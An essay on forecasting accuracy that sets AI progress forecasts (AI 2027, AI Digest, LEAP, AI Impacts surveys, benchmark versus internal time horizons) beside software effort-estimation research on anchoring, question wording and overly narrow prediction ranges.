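Uplift, the amount by which AI tools speed up software research, was also behind schedule. One of the graders put its pace at 17 percent slower than predicted, in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. Most of the shortfall came from overestimating the starting point. After a METR trial found that early-2025 tools slowed some developers down, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of what uplift had been when it wrote the scenario. In a reply to readers, it said that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally thought uplift was at the start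 of the year. Similarly, a software project reported as half finished when it is only a quarter finished can look late even if the later work goes as fast as planned.

The group also used its grade to correct the schedule. The year 2027 ran from about 1.7 to 2.7 years after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 2.6 and 4.2 years, which moves the predicted takeover of research from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected compute to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the period later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This kind of correction assumes that the average pace over the nine months will continue, including on work that had not started.

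A larger group of enthusiasts forecast test results more accurately. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people around the start of that year. Most had a few years' experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

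| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
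| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected models to fail 12 percent of the problems and the models failed 19 percent. They underestimated scores on Cybench by more, expecting models to fail 38 percent of the problems when the models failed 18 percent.

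Many forecasters thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, because the scores would bring scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, they correctly pointed out that companies optimise their models for the test, but scores then stalled below the level they expected. The median forecaster gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks to "high", which it did.

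Revenue was the largest miss that had practical consequences. Part of the miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while a more accurate figure for December was about $6.4 billion. But even from the better figure, forecasters who expected revenue to double or triple would have reached at most about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

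Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third among the 421, missed in the same way. She reported on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every test, with FrontierMath as the exception, and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion had been too low. In 2026 she was too cautious about capabilities as well, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that by March her forecast for software time horizons at the end of the year already looked too low.

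Meanwhile the two camps have moved toward each other. The AI Futures Project's expected dates moved later during 2025, while LEAP's panel raised its average forecast of AI's impact by 2040. The institute asked the panel about this twice, nine months apart, using a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answers by a level or less, but 15 percent moved up by more than a level and 11 percent moved down by more than a level.

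### Test scores and daily work

A forecaster can correctly predict a model's test results and still be wrong about what it does at work. In a dispute over this in November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that time horizons based on benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI, are far longer than the horizons OpenAI and Google see internally. He estimated benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For the same models, the benchmark horizon at 80 percent success was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The gap was even larger for the best models on 1 September. Naam put their benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

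OpenAI had published the underlying data in two reports, one in September and one in November. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), explained the method. An AI classifier judged whether the work that researchers had handed to agents succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The November report counted tasks that agents completed without any intervention. The first two rows of the next table show its results, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

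The last two rows are rough calculations from those results. They assume that success falls along an S-shaped curve as task length increases on a logarithmic scale, and that each band's typical task lies in the middle of its range on that scale.

| OpenAI's agents, without human intervention | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
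| Task length with 50% success (calculated) | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Task length with 80% success (calculated) | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The calculated 80 percent horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison and has hardly grown since March. Naam also found that it grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. But the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not very far from METR's 3.6 months. The same data therefore support both the view that AI is improving very fast at real work and the view that it has barely become more reliable. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they require extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the two bands.

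The 80 percent horizon could stall because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If more than one in five of the tasks researchers hand over were impossible, or too vague to do without asking questions, no model could reach 80 percent at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections readers raised. Counting only tasks completed without intervention is also strict, since a researcher who steers an agent halfway through may still save hours. METR's tasks, unlike most office work, have clear instructions and a checkable result.

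The benchmark side of Naam's ratio may also be too high. METR's 27 hours in November was for 50 percent success, while Naam's 26.7 hours was for 80 percent success and for a date almost three months earlier, so some of the 133-fold gap probably comes from converting one set of tests into another. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated between March and October, so better choices of task could explain part of the improvement. Success also varied a lot by type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

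Other evidence also suggests that models do worse on open-ended work than on tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

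Some of Naam's critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders cannot easily check this. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The dispute is a reason to score forecasts of AI time horizons separately from forecasts of when AI could replace programmers, though people often treat the two as one. The AI 2027 group forecast the growth of METR's time horizons fairly well on one version of its path. It then used those horizons to estimate when AI could replace programmers, and Naam's data cast doubt on that step. A LEAP forecaster's guess of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 was far too low for METR's tasks but far too high for a typical request at OpenAI.

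### Why forecasters missed

A common explanation for forecasts that are too low is that people expect linear growth when a quantity is doubling. LEAP's forecasts can be used to test this, because the same survey asked when the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December 2026, a doubling about every seven months. It would reach eight hours in autumn 2027 if it kept doubling at that rate, or in autumn 2028 if it grew linearly by 2.7 hours a year.

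The median superforecaster said 2028, which is consistent with linear extrapolation. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037, so both expected progress to be slower than linear. The median answers to the two questions may have come from different experts, and some panellists may have expected a real slowdown, but linear thinking cannot be the whole reason. It also fails to explain the revenue forecasts, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple and it grew faster than that.

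The choice of questions also affects which way forecasts miss. People who write forecasting questions about AI choose tests that models have not yet mastered and that companies are working on, and the best score on such a test can only rise. Questions about climate technology often concern ambitious projects that governments hope will succeed, and such projects often disappoint. A set of questions about AI products that companies had announced might have made the same forecasters look too optimistic. When forecasters choose their own questions, their hit rate is hard to interpret without stated probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48 percent hit rate could be good if the predictions were bold or poor if they were safe.

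The choice of forecasters may matter less than one would expect. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later, although these beliefs were related to how high they guessed on the tests. The XPT result was similar.

The gap between tests and real use can explain why forecasts of test scores and of revenue missed in opposite directions. Customers will pay for a system that fails half the time if they can check its work quickly and the successes save enough. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures, and the median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Forecasters who believed that high scores would not translate into useful work, or who judged usefulness by reliability alone, would have guessed revenue too low.

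Whether people predict their own work or somebody else's also seems to matter. The students in the planning fallacy experiments tended to be optimistic only about their own work. In 2022, superforecasters, who are outsiders to AI, expected less AI progress than the domain experts did. In climate technology the domain experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, but they were more wrong. This fits the idea that people expect too much of their own field, and that AI experts were less wrong only because their field moved unusually fast. But the evidence is thin, and in LEAP's spring survey the superforecasters expected eight-hour horizons two years earlier than the experts did.

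Laboratories that predict their own products are the closest match to software estimators. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month it declared the goal met. If so, there was no overrun, but OpenAI also chose the definition. The system had to complete clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher several days. The same report shows that agents often needed help with tasks of four to eight hours. Software teams can usually deliver on time if they can decide what counts as finished. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

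## Anchors and question wording

The same forecaster may give a different forecast on the same subject if the person asking mentions a number first, uses a different unit, or turns the question around. Software researchers can easily test these effects by giving two groups of developers the same specification with one sentence changed. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65 articles and found that the most studied bias, covered in 26 of them, was anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate towards it. Researchers have run fewer experiments on AI forecasts, but some of the differences they found are far larger than those in software estimation.

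Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 for some participants and 65 for others. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although participants believed the wheel was random.

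### A manager's guess

Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook at the University of Toronto looked for the same effect in software estimates. In the experiment reported in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation* (Aranda, 2005), 23 people, mostly computer science graduate students, each estimated how many months it would take to build a system for analysing foreign trade statistics. They read a ten-page requirements report and three pages about the client and the developers. Most spent one to two hours on the task.

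The documents came in three versions, which differed only in a quotation from one of the client's managers. The manager guessed that the project would take about 2 months in one version and about 20 months in another, and gave no figure in the third. In all three, the manager admitted having no experience and said the client would wait for the participants' own calculations. The average estimate was 6.8 months after the low guess, 8.3 months without a guess and 17.4 months after the high one.

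The high guess clearly raised the estimates. The low guess may have had no effect, since the difference between 6.8 and 8.3 months could easily be chance in groups of nine and six people. The high guess also raised the estimates of the 13 participants who had estimated real projects, who averaged 7.8 months after the low guess, 9.0 with no guess and 17.8 after the high one. On average, participants thought their estimates could be off by 26 percent. With that margin, the range for the full group ends at 8.6 months after the low guess and starts at 12.9 after the high one, so the two ranges don't overlap.

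An anchor can affect estimates even when it is implausible. Researchers at Simula told groups of software professionals that a customer expected a task to take 800, 40 or 4 hours, and asked them to ignore this. Their median estimates were 300, 100 and 60 hours respectively, compared with 160 hours from professionals who heard no figure. Nobody could have done the job in 4 hours, yet that figure lowered the estimates more than 40 hours did. In another Simula study, professionals who had seen a customer's expectation said it had influenced them only a little or not at all.

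Erik Løhre, a psychologist whom Jørgensen supervised at Simula, found similar effects in trials with 381 professional developers, as reported in Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time*. Developers who first considered whether a library system would take less than 10 hours estimated about 30 hours, while a control group estimated 60. For another application, the researchers asked how likely it was that the work would take less than 1,000 hours. Nearly everyone thought 1,000 hours was plenty, but their estimates still averaged 160 hours, compared with 40 in the control group.

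When a Norwegian public agency invited companies to bid for a software project, it announced an initial budget of €25 million, and most bids came in near that figure. The project had cost about €80 million, an overrun of 220 percent, when the agency cancelled it. The announced budget may have anchored the bidders' estimates too low, or some bidders may have known that the work would cost more and bid what the client seemed willing to pay.

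### Weaker effects in the field

In most of these experiments people had little time and nothing at stake, so Jørgensen and his colleague Stein Grimstad tried a more realistic test, which Aranda (2011) reviews in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*. They paid 46 outsourcing companies from various countries to estimate the same five projects. They randomly gave some companies the original specifications and others altered ones. One alteration shortened the document without changing its content. The others mentioned how little effort the old system had taken, stated the client's unrealistically low cost expectations, or set a short development period.

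Most of the effects went in the expected direction, but they were much smaller than in the laboratory and often not statistically significant. The short development period had the strongest effect, with companies giving lower estimates when the client wanted the work finished within three weeks of the start. A tight deadline tends to increase the hours, though, because more people have to work at once and spend time coordinating.

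Document length gives the clearest comparison between the laboratory and field experiments. In the laboratory, professionals estimated 117 hours on average from a one-page specification and 173 hours, or 48 percent more, from a version stretched to seven pages by wider margins and larger type. In the field, the median estimate was 295 hours for a 3-page version and 330 hours, or 12 percent more, for a 12-page version.

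Companies that estimate for a living spend more time on the work and have relevant experience, which may protect them. The field result is also imprecise, because each version had only about two dozen companies and their estimates for the same project can differ enormously. The true effect could be zero or several times as large. But the laboratory effects appear in different groups of people. *Software development estimation biases* (Aranda, 2012) describes three experiments in which Jørgensen and Grimstad compared 374 developers from outsourcing companies by nationality, experience, role and other traits, and found the bias along most of these dimensions.

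### Units, formats and the previous task

The wording of a question can influence the answer even without a misleading number. Professionals gave much lower estimates for a task described as a minor extension than for the same task described as new functionality.

The unit of time also affects estimates. *The Effect of the Time Unit on Software Development Effort Estimates* (2015) reports an experiment with 22 experienced project managers at a large software company. Some estimated a project in hours, and others estimated it in workdays and converted the result into hours at their own rate. The first group averaged 84.5 hours and the second 266. A few very high answers widened that gap, and the medians were 77 and 115 hours. Seven companies that built a slightly larger version of the system needed between about 50 and 500 hours, with a median of about 200, so the managers who estimated in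 hours were probably too low. In a later experiment with 74 professionals, the estimates for a small task were 45 hours when made in hours and 88 when made in workdays. For a larger task, they were 224 and 335.

There are two likely reasons. A person who asks for an answer in days seems to expect a bigger job than one who asks for hours. Forty hours also feels like more time than five days, so people may think they can fit more work into it. The effect appears outside software too. When researchers gave judges hypothetical criminal cases, those who set sentences in years averaged 9.7 years, while those who set them in months averaged the equivalent of 5.5 years.

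Asking how much work can be done in a given time, rather than how long the work will take, can have an even larger effect. In Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik's *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, 54 people at a web development company estimated the same small system. One group estimated how many hours it would take. The other estimated how much of it the company could finish in a first week of 30 hours, and then how many hours the rest would need. The median total was 220 hours for the first group and 85 for the second. Earlier, 46 outsourcing companies had estimated almost the same system at a median of 190 hours, so 85 was probably too low.

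The people who started with the first week seem to have assumed that the work would go very fast and kept to that speed. They allowed about 10 hours per requirement in the first week and 13 afterwards, compared with 28 in the other group. In a repeat of the experiment with other professionals, the medians were 200 and 120 hours, but individual answers varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

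Two further experiments with students suggest that the first time frame works as an anchor. In one, students estimated how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages by hand. The median estimate was 270 minutes among those who first said how much the friend could copy in half an hour, and 420 minutes among those who started with two hours. In the other, a reading task, starting with a five-hour frame, close to the time the whole task needed, did not lower the estimates. Anchoring of this kind is a problem for development teams that plan a week or two at a time, since they regularly have to say how much they can finish by a fixed date. Teams that base the answer on how much they finished in previous weeks seem to predict fairly well.

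People's estimates also depend on what they estimated just before. Simula researchers asked software professionals to estimate a medium-sized task. The median estimate was 195 hours for those who had just estimated a large task and 95 for those who had just estimated a small one.

Language models, at least older ones, are also affected by how the question is worded. *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* (2025) repeated the reversed-question experiments on GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, using 88 project specifications. Like people, the models gave lower estimates when the question started from a fixed amount of time. A manager who asks a model for a second opinion should therefore not assume that the wording has no effect.

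### Teaching people about anchors

If people don't notice anchors, teaching them about anchoring might help. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, tested this with 410 developers from 15 companies in seven countries. First, 118 of the developers attended a workshop of two to three hours on biases, including anchoring. Then half of the 410 said whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and the other half said whether they had written fewer than 200. Finally, all of them estimated how many lines they had written per hour.

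Without the workshop, the average estimate was 13 lines per hour after the low anchor and 86 after the high one. With the workshop, the averages were 10 and 31. (These averages exclude the highest fifth and the lowest fifth of the answers.) The gap shrank from 73 lines per hour to 21, so 29 percent of the bias remained when measured as a difference. The high-anchor estimate was 6.6 times the low one without the workshop and 3.1 times with it, so about 60 percent of the gap remained on a logarithmic scale. The ratio is the better guide here, as it is for estimates in general, so the workshop probably removed less than half of the bias.

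Even that may overstate how much the workshop helped. The researchers randomized which anchor people saw, but not who attended the workshop. The developers without a workshop came from earlier experiments, partly in other countries, and productivity estimates differed a lot by country. Shepperd and colleagues left three countries out of part of the analysis for this reason. The workshop also taught people about excessive optimism, which might have led them to claim lower productivity whatever anchor they saw. It took place immediately before the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The abstract gives the impression that 0.72 is the effect size of the bias left after the workshop, but in the body of the paper it is the effect size of the workshop itself.

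The next table compares the anchoring experiments. The last column shows how far the estimates moved, as a percentage of the distance between the two anchors, with both measured in logarithms. It would be 0 percent if people ignored the anchors and 100 percent if they copied them.

| Experiment | Anchors | Typical estimates | Pull of the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune | 10 and 65 | 25 and 45 percent | 31% |
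| Manager's guess | 2 and 20 months | 6 and 16 months (medians) | 43% |
| Customer's expectation | 4 and 800 hours | 60 and 300 hours | 30% |
| Productivity, no workshop | 1 and 200 lines per hour | 13 and 86 lines | 36% |
| Productivity, after workshop | 1 and 200 lines per hour | 10 and 31 lines | 21% |

With a pull of 30 to 40 percent, an anchor ten times as high raises the estimate by 100 to 150 percent, several times the average overrun in the software surveys.

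### One AI milestone, several dates

The best evidence on how question wording affects AI forecasts comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each time they randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions.

One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent (the fixed-probability version). Others estimated the chance of reaching the milestone within certain numbers of years (the fixed-year version). A consistent forecaster would describe the same distribution either way.

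The two question wordings produced inconsistent forecasts. In 2016, respondents who were given a fixed probability of 50 percent and asked for the number of years gave a median of 40. Respondents who were given a fixed period of 40 years and asked for the probability gave a median of only 30 percent. Fixed-year questions also tended to produce later forecasts for particular tasks and occupations. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 50 percent presupposes that it will, while someone asked for a probability can easily give a low one.

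Fixing the amount of time made software estimators more optimistic, but fixing the year made AI forecasters more cautious. The software group estimated an amount of work and the AI group estimated a probability, so a survey designer can't use the software result to predict which way a new wording will push AI forecasts.

The definition of the milestone made a larger difference. The survey asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. They first forecast when machines could do several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then when all occupations would be fully automatable, which the survey called full automation of labor. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2016 the median time to a 50 percent chance was 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all occupations.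 In the fixed-year version, the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for tasks and 0.01 percent for occupations.

These are simple medians. For the published dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both versions of the question. The table shows the years when the averaged curve reaches 50 percent.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap | Ratio of waiting times |
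|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |

The inconsistency persisted from the 2016 survey to the 2023 survey. The gap in years narrowed, but the shorter wait fell by a larger proportion than the longer one, so the ratio between the two waiting times grew.

Nobody has established why the two dates differ so much. The order of the questions may matter, as it did for the developers who had just estimated a large task. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may have a harder case in mind than someone who thinks about tasks in general. Some respondents may also have read "full automation" as machines actually replacing people, although the question was about feasibility, and so forecast laws and customs as well as technology.

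Changes between surveys that ask the same questions are easier to trust than the dates themselves. Grace and colleagues kept their main questions the same, so much of the distortion from the wording should cancel out in comparisons between years. The 13-year drop in the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, is therefore evidence of how researchers' opinions changed, even if neither date is a reliable forecast. But anyone who compares dates from differently worded surveys could mistake an effect of the wording for a change of opinion.

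### Percentages and odds

Estimates of very small probabilities depend even more on the answer format. Alongside the 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was about 5 percent. Another group saw the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

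The second group's format differed in two ways, and each could lower the answer. It asked for odds, which people can make as small as they like, whereas many people who fill in a percentage seem to treat 1 percent as the minimum. It also listed rare events, whose tiny probabilities served as anchors. So the lower figure is not necessarily what people "really" thought. Most of them had probably never considered the question and had no stable opinion for any format to reveal.

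Averaging the two versions doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 5 percent and 1 in 15 million is 2.5 percent, or 1 in 40. The geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 17,000. A newspaper could honestly report any of these four numbers as the public's estimate of the risk of extinction.

These respondents were members of the public, and experts who have thought about the risk for years may give steadier answers. The public's answers still matter because surveys often compare them with the experts'. If the two groups answer in different formats, any difference between their answers may come mostly from the formats.

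### Forecasting what the panel will say

Forecasters sometimes answer the question correctly, but the people who report the results misread it. This happened with an early question on LEAP, the institute's monthly panel. The panellists read three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research within weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The moderate scenario falls in between.

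The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality, rather than how likely each scenario was. The panel can vote then, so the answer can be checked. But the institute first reported the averages as probabilities, with a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario and 28 percent of the slow one.

Readers objected that the rapid scenario could be the closest of the three without coming true in full, so "closest to reality" is a weaker claim than the report suggested. They also objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose Dora is certain the panel will vote 23 percent for rapid, 49 for moderate and 28 for slow. Emil thinks there is a 23 percent chance that AI will progress so fast that everyone votes for rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 23 percent for rapid, but Dora sees no chance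 that rapid will win the vote, and Emil sees a 23 percent chance. Nobody can tell from the published average how many panellists think like Dora and how many like Emil.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The panellists' own probabilities remain unknown, however, because the institute did not ask for them. It could have asked forecasters to predict the panel's vote and also give their own view, then compared the answers.

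### Which remedies have evidence

Warnings do little to reduce the effect of anchors. The Simula researchers told professionals to ignore the customer's figure, and the manager in Aranda's experiment admitted to being a poor judge, but the figures still influenced the estimates. Mohanani and colleagues write that training with extensive feedback may work better but can be very expensive, and they describe changing the task as an alternative. In the InfoQ article, Jørgensen similarly advised companies to remove misleading numbers from documents before estimators see them, because he knew of no reliable way to recover from such numbers.

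This remedy has the best support, since the control groups in the experiments show what people estimate when nobody has given them a number. It is harder to apply to AI. A survey can collect each expert's forecast before showing the panel's median, just as developers playing planning poker reveal their estimates together, but the experts have probably already seen public predictions. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

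Forecasting questions should also keep some numbers. The best current score on a test, for example, is evidence about next year's score, and forecasters would do worse without it. These numbers need to be correct and up to date. An outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey accounted for part of the forecasters' error. Forecasters can also learn from other people's predictions, but if they all see the same prediction first, their errors will be similar and averaging won't remove them.

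Asking a question in several forms makes a bias visible, though it doesn't remove it. With only one version of the question, the 2016 survey would have produced a single date with no sign that it depended on the wording. Researchers can randomly assign the versions to different people, as AI Impacts did, or give both to the same person. Someone who answers both can notice a contradiction and reconsider, but the first answer may anchor the second, so the order should also be random.

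Randomly assigning respondents to two wordings halves the size of each group and widens the margin of chance error in each by about 40 percent. This hardly matters for a survey of 2,778 researchers, because the gap between wordings is much larger than the chance error, but it might matter for a panel of a few dozen specialists on one subject. The researchers should then publish the result for each wording as well as the combined one, since the combined date depends on how many people got each version.

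None of this shows which wording gives the most accurate forecast. In software, researchers could compare estimates with the hours companies needed, so they could tell that project managers who estimated in hours probably gave estimates that were too low. AI surveys can do the same with questions that resolve soon. If half of LEAP's panel gave a median for a test score at the end of the year and the other half gave the probability that the score would pass certain levels, the institute could score both versions the following January. The better version for a test score might not be the better one for a milestone decades away, but the results would provide some evidence for choosing between them.

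## Ranges that are too narrow, and what feedback does

To set a budget, managers need to know how far an estimate could be off. Many therefore also ask developers for a minimum and maximum number of hours, and tell them to be 90 percent sure, or "almost sure", that the actual hours will fall between the two. They then base the project's reserve on the gap between the estimate and the maximum. Far fewer than 90 percent of these ranges contain the actual hours.

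### How often the ranges hold

Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students to estimate how long their own projects would take. Their ranges should have contained 98 percent of the outcomes, but 40 to 50 percent fell outside. The ranges were no better when students estimated subtasks separately, answered differently worded questions or had training in estimation. A procedure that encouraged generous limits did help, raising the share of outcomes within the ranges from about 60 to about 70 percent, according to Jørgensen and Moløkken in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*.

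Professionals did no better in *Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken). They set a minimum and maximum number of hours for each of the 49 activities in three company projects, and the actual hours were supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside that range. They fell inside it for only about 35 percent of the activities. Yet the estimates of total hours for the three projects were off by only 6, 13 and 15 percent, so errors on single activities must have largely cancelled out.

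In another of their studies, 20 professionals at one company estimated a project that the company had already completed in about 2,400 hours. All 20 estimates were below that figure, and only two of the 90 percent ranges included it. This is weaker evidence than it looks because all the ranges are for one project, which may have gone worse than usual, although its leader remembered no exceptional problems.

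Later studies found higher hit rates, but they were still too low. The table includes results from *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg) and *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* (Jørgensen).

| Study | Who gave the ranges | Stated chance | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connolly and Dean | Programming students | 98% | 50–60% |
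| Jørgensen and colleagues | Three company projects | "Very unlikely" to fall outside | 35% |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | 13 student projects | 90% | 62% |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | 20 professionals, one project | 90% | 10% |
| Jørgensen and Sjøberg | 13 professionals, after practice | 90% | 68% |
| Jørgensen | 47 projects at two companies | 90% | 74% |

### Why they stay narrow

People seem to pay little attention to how confident they are asked to be in a range. Jørgensen and colleagues split 105 students into four groups and asked each group to estimate the same programming task with a range they were 50, 75, 90 or 99 percent sure of. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50 percent group and 0.7 times in each of the others. If 0.8 was right for 50 percent, a 90 percent range should have been about 2.0 times the estimate and a 99 percent range 3.1 times. A student asked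 for both would probably have given a wider range for 99 percent than for 50, but managers usually ask for only one.

Developers also have a reason to keep their ranges narrow. One told the researchers that a very wide range would suggest "a total lack of competence". To test whether managers agree, the researchers showed 37 professionals with some management experience the records of two developers who had estimated the same five tasks. Both developers claimed to be 90 percent sure of their ranges. One gave narrow ranges, which included the actual effort for three tasks, and the other gave wide ranges, which included it for four. Thirty-five of the professionals preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and 29 thought this developer knew more about the tasks. More of them thought the developer with the wide ranges understood the uncertainty better, but this rarely affected their choice.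 In other experiments, Jørgensen found that a narrow range made a developer look competent even when people knew that the actual effort had fallen outside it.

Few companies would notice from their own records that their ranges are too narrow. Jørgensen and colleagues reviewed more than 100 projects at six organisations. About 30 percent had set ranges for their activities, but only three projects had recorded the actual hours in a form that allowed a comparison.

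Knowing the work well may even make the ranges worse. In the 2,400-hour project, none of the ten project managers and software developers gave a range that reached the actual figure. The two people whose ranges did were engagement managers, who deal with contracts and customers. The developers had listed the work in much more detail, which can make an estimate feel complete even when items are missing.

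### Three-point estimates

PERT, a planning method that many project managers learn, depends on these ranges. For each task, an estimator gives a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The expected hours are the minimum plus four times the most likely value plus the maximum, all divided by six. The standard deviation is the maximum minus the minimum, divided by six. As Jørgensen complained on InfoQ, the method simply assumes that people can set realistic limits.

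Suppose a developer thinks a task will most likely take 100 hours, with a minimum of 80 and a maximum of 130. PERT gives an expected value of 102 hours and a standard deviation of 8. For a project of 16 such tasks, the expected total is 1,627 hours. If the tasks vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 33 hours, and a budget of 1,682 hours should be enough in 95 percent of cases.

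Now suppose that tasks estimated at 100 hours really have a median of 122 hours and a 90 percent range of 63 to 236 (the next part derives these figures from past errors). The developer's ranges would then contain about 42 percent of the outcomes, similar to the share for the company projects above. The 16 tasks together would take about 2,120 hours on average, and the 1,682-hour budget would be enough only about 2 percent of the time.

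Putting the realistic limits of 63 and 236 into the PERT formula raises the budget to about 2,050 hours, which would be enough roughly 40 percent of the time. The budget is still too low because the formula gives the long right tail too little weight and treats the limits as six standard deviations apart, while a 90 percent range on a bell curve spans only 3.3.

### Ranges from past errors

A company can avoid asking for limits altogether and calculate them from its past estimation errors. This is the remedy with the best support.

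Suppose a company divides the actual hours of its past projects by the estimated hours, and the natural logarithms of these ratios have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The mean implies that a project typically takes 1.22 times its estimate. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, 90 percent of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, or between −0.46 and 0.86, which correspond to factors of 0.63 and 2.36. A new project estimated at 100 hours therefore has a median forecast of 122 hours and a 90 percent range of 63 to 236 hours.

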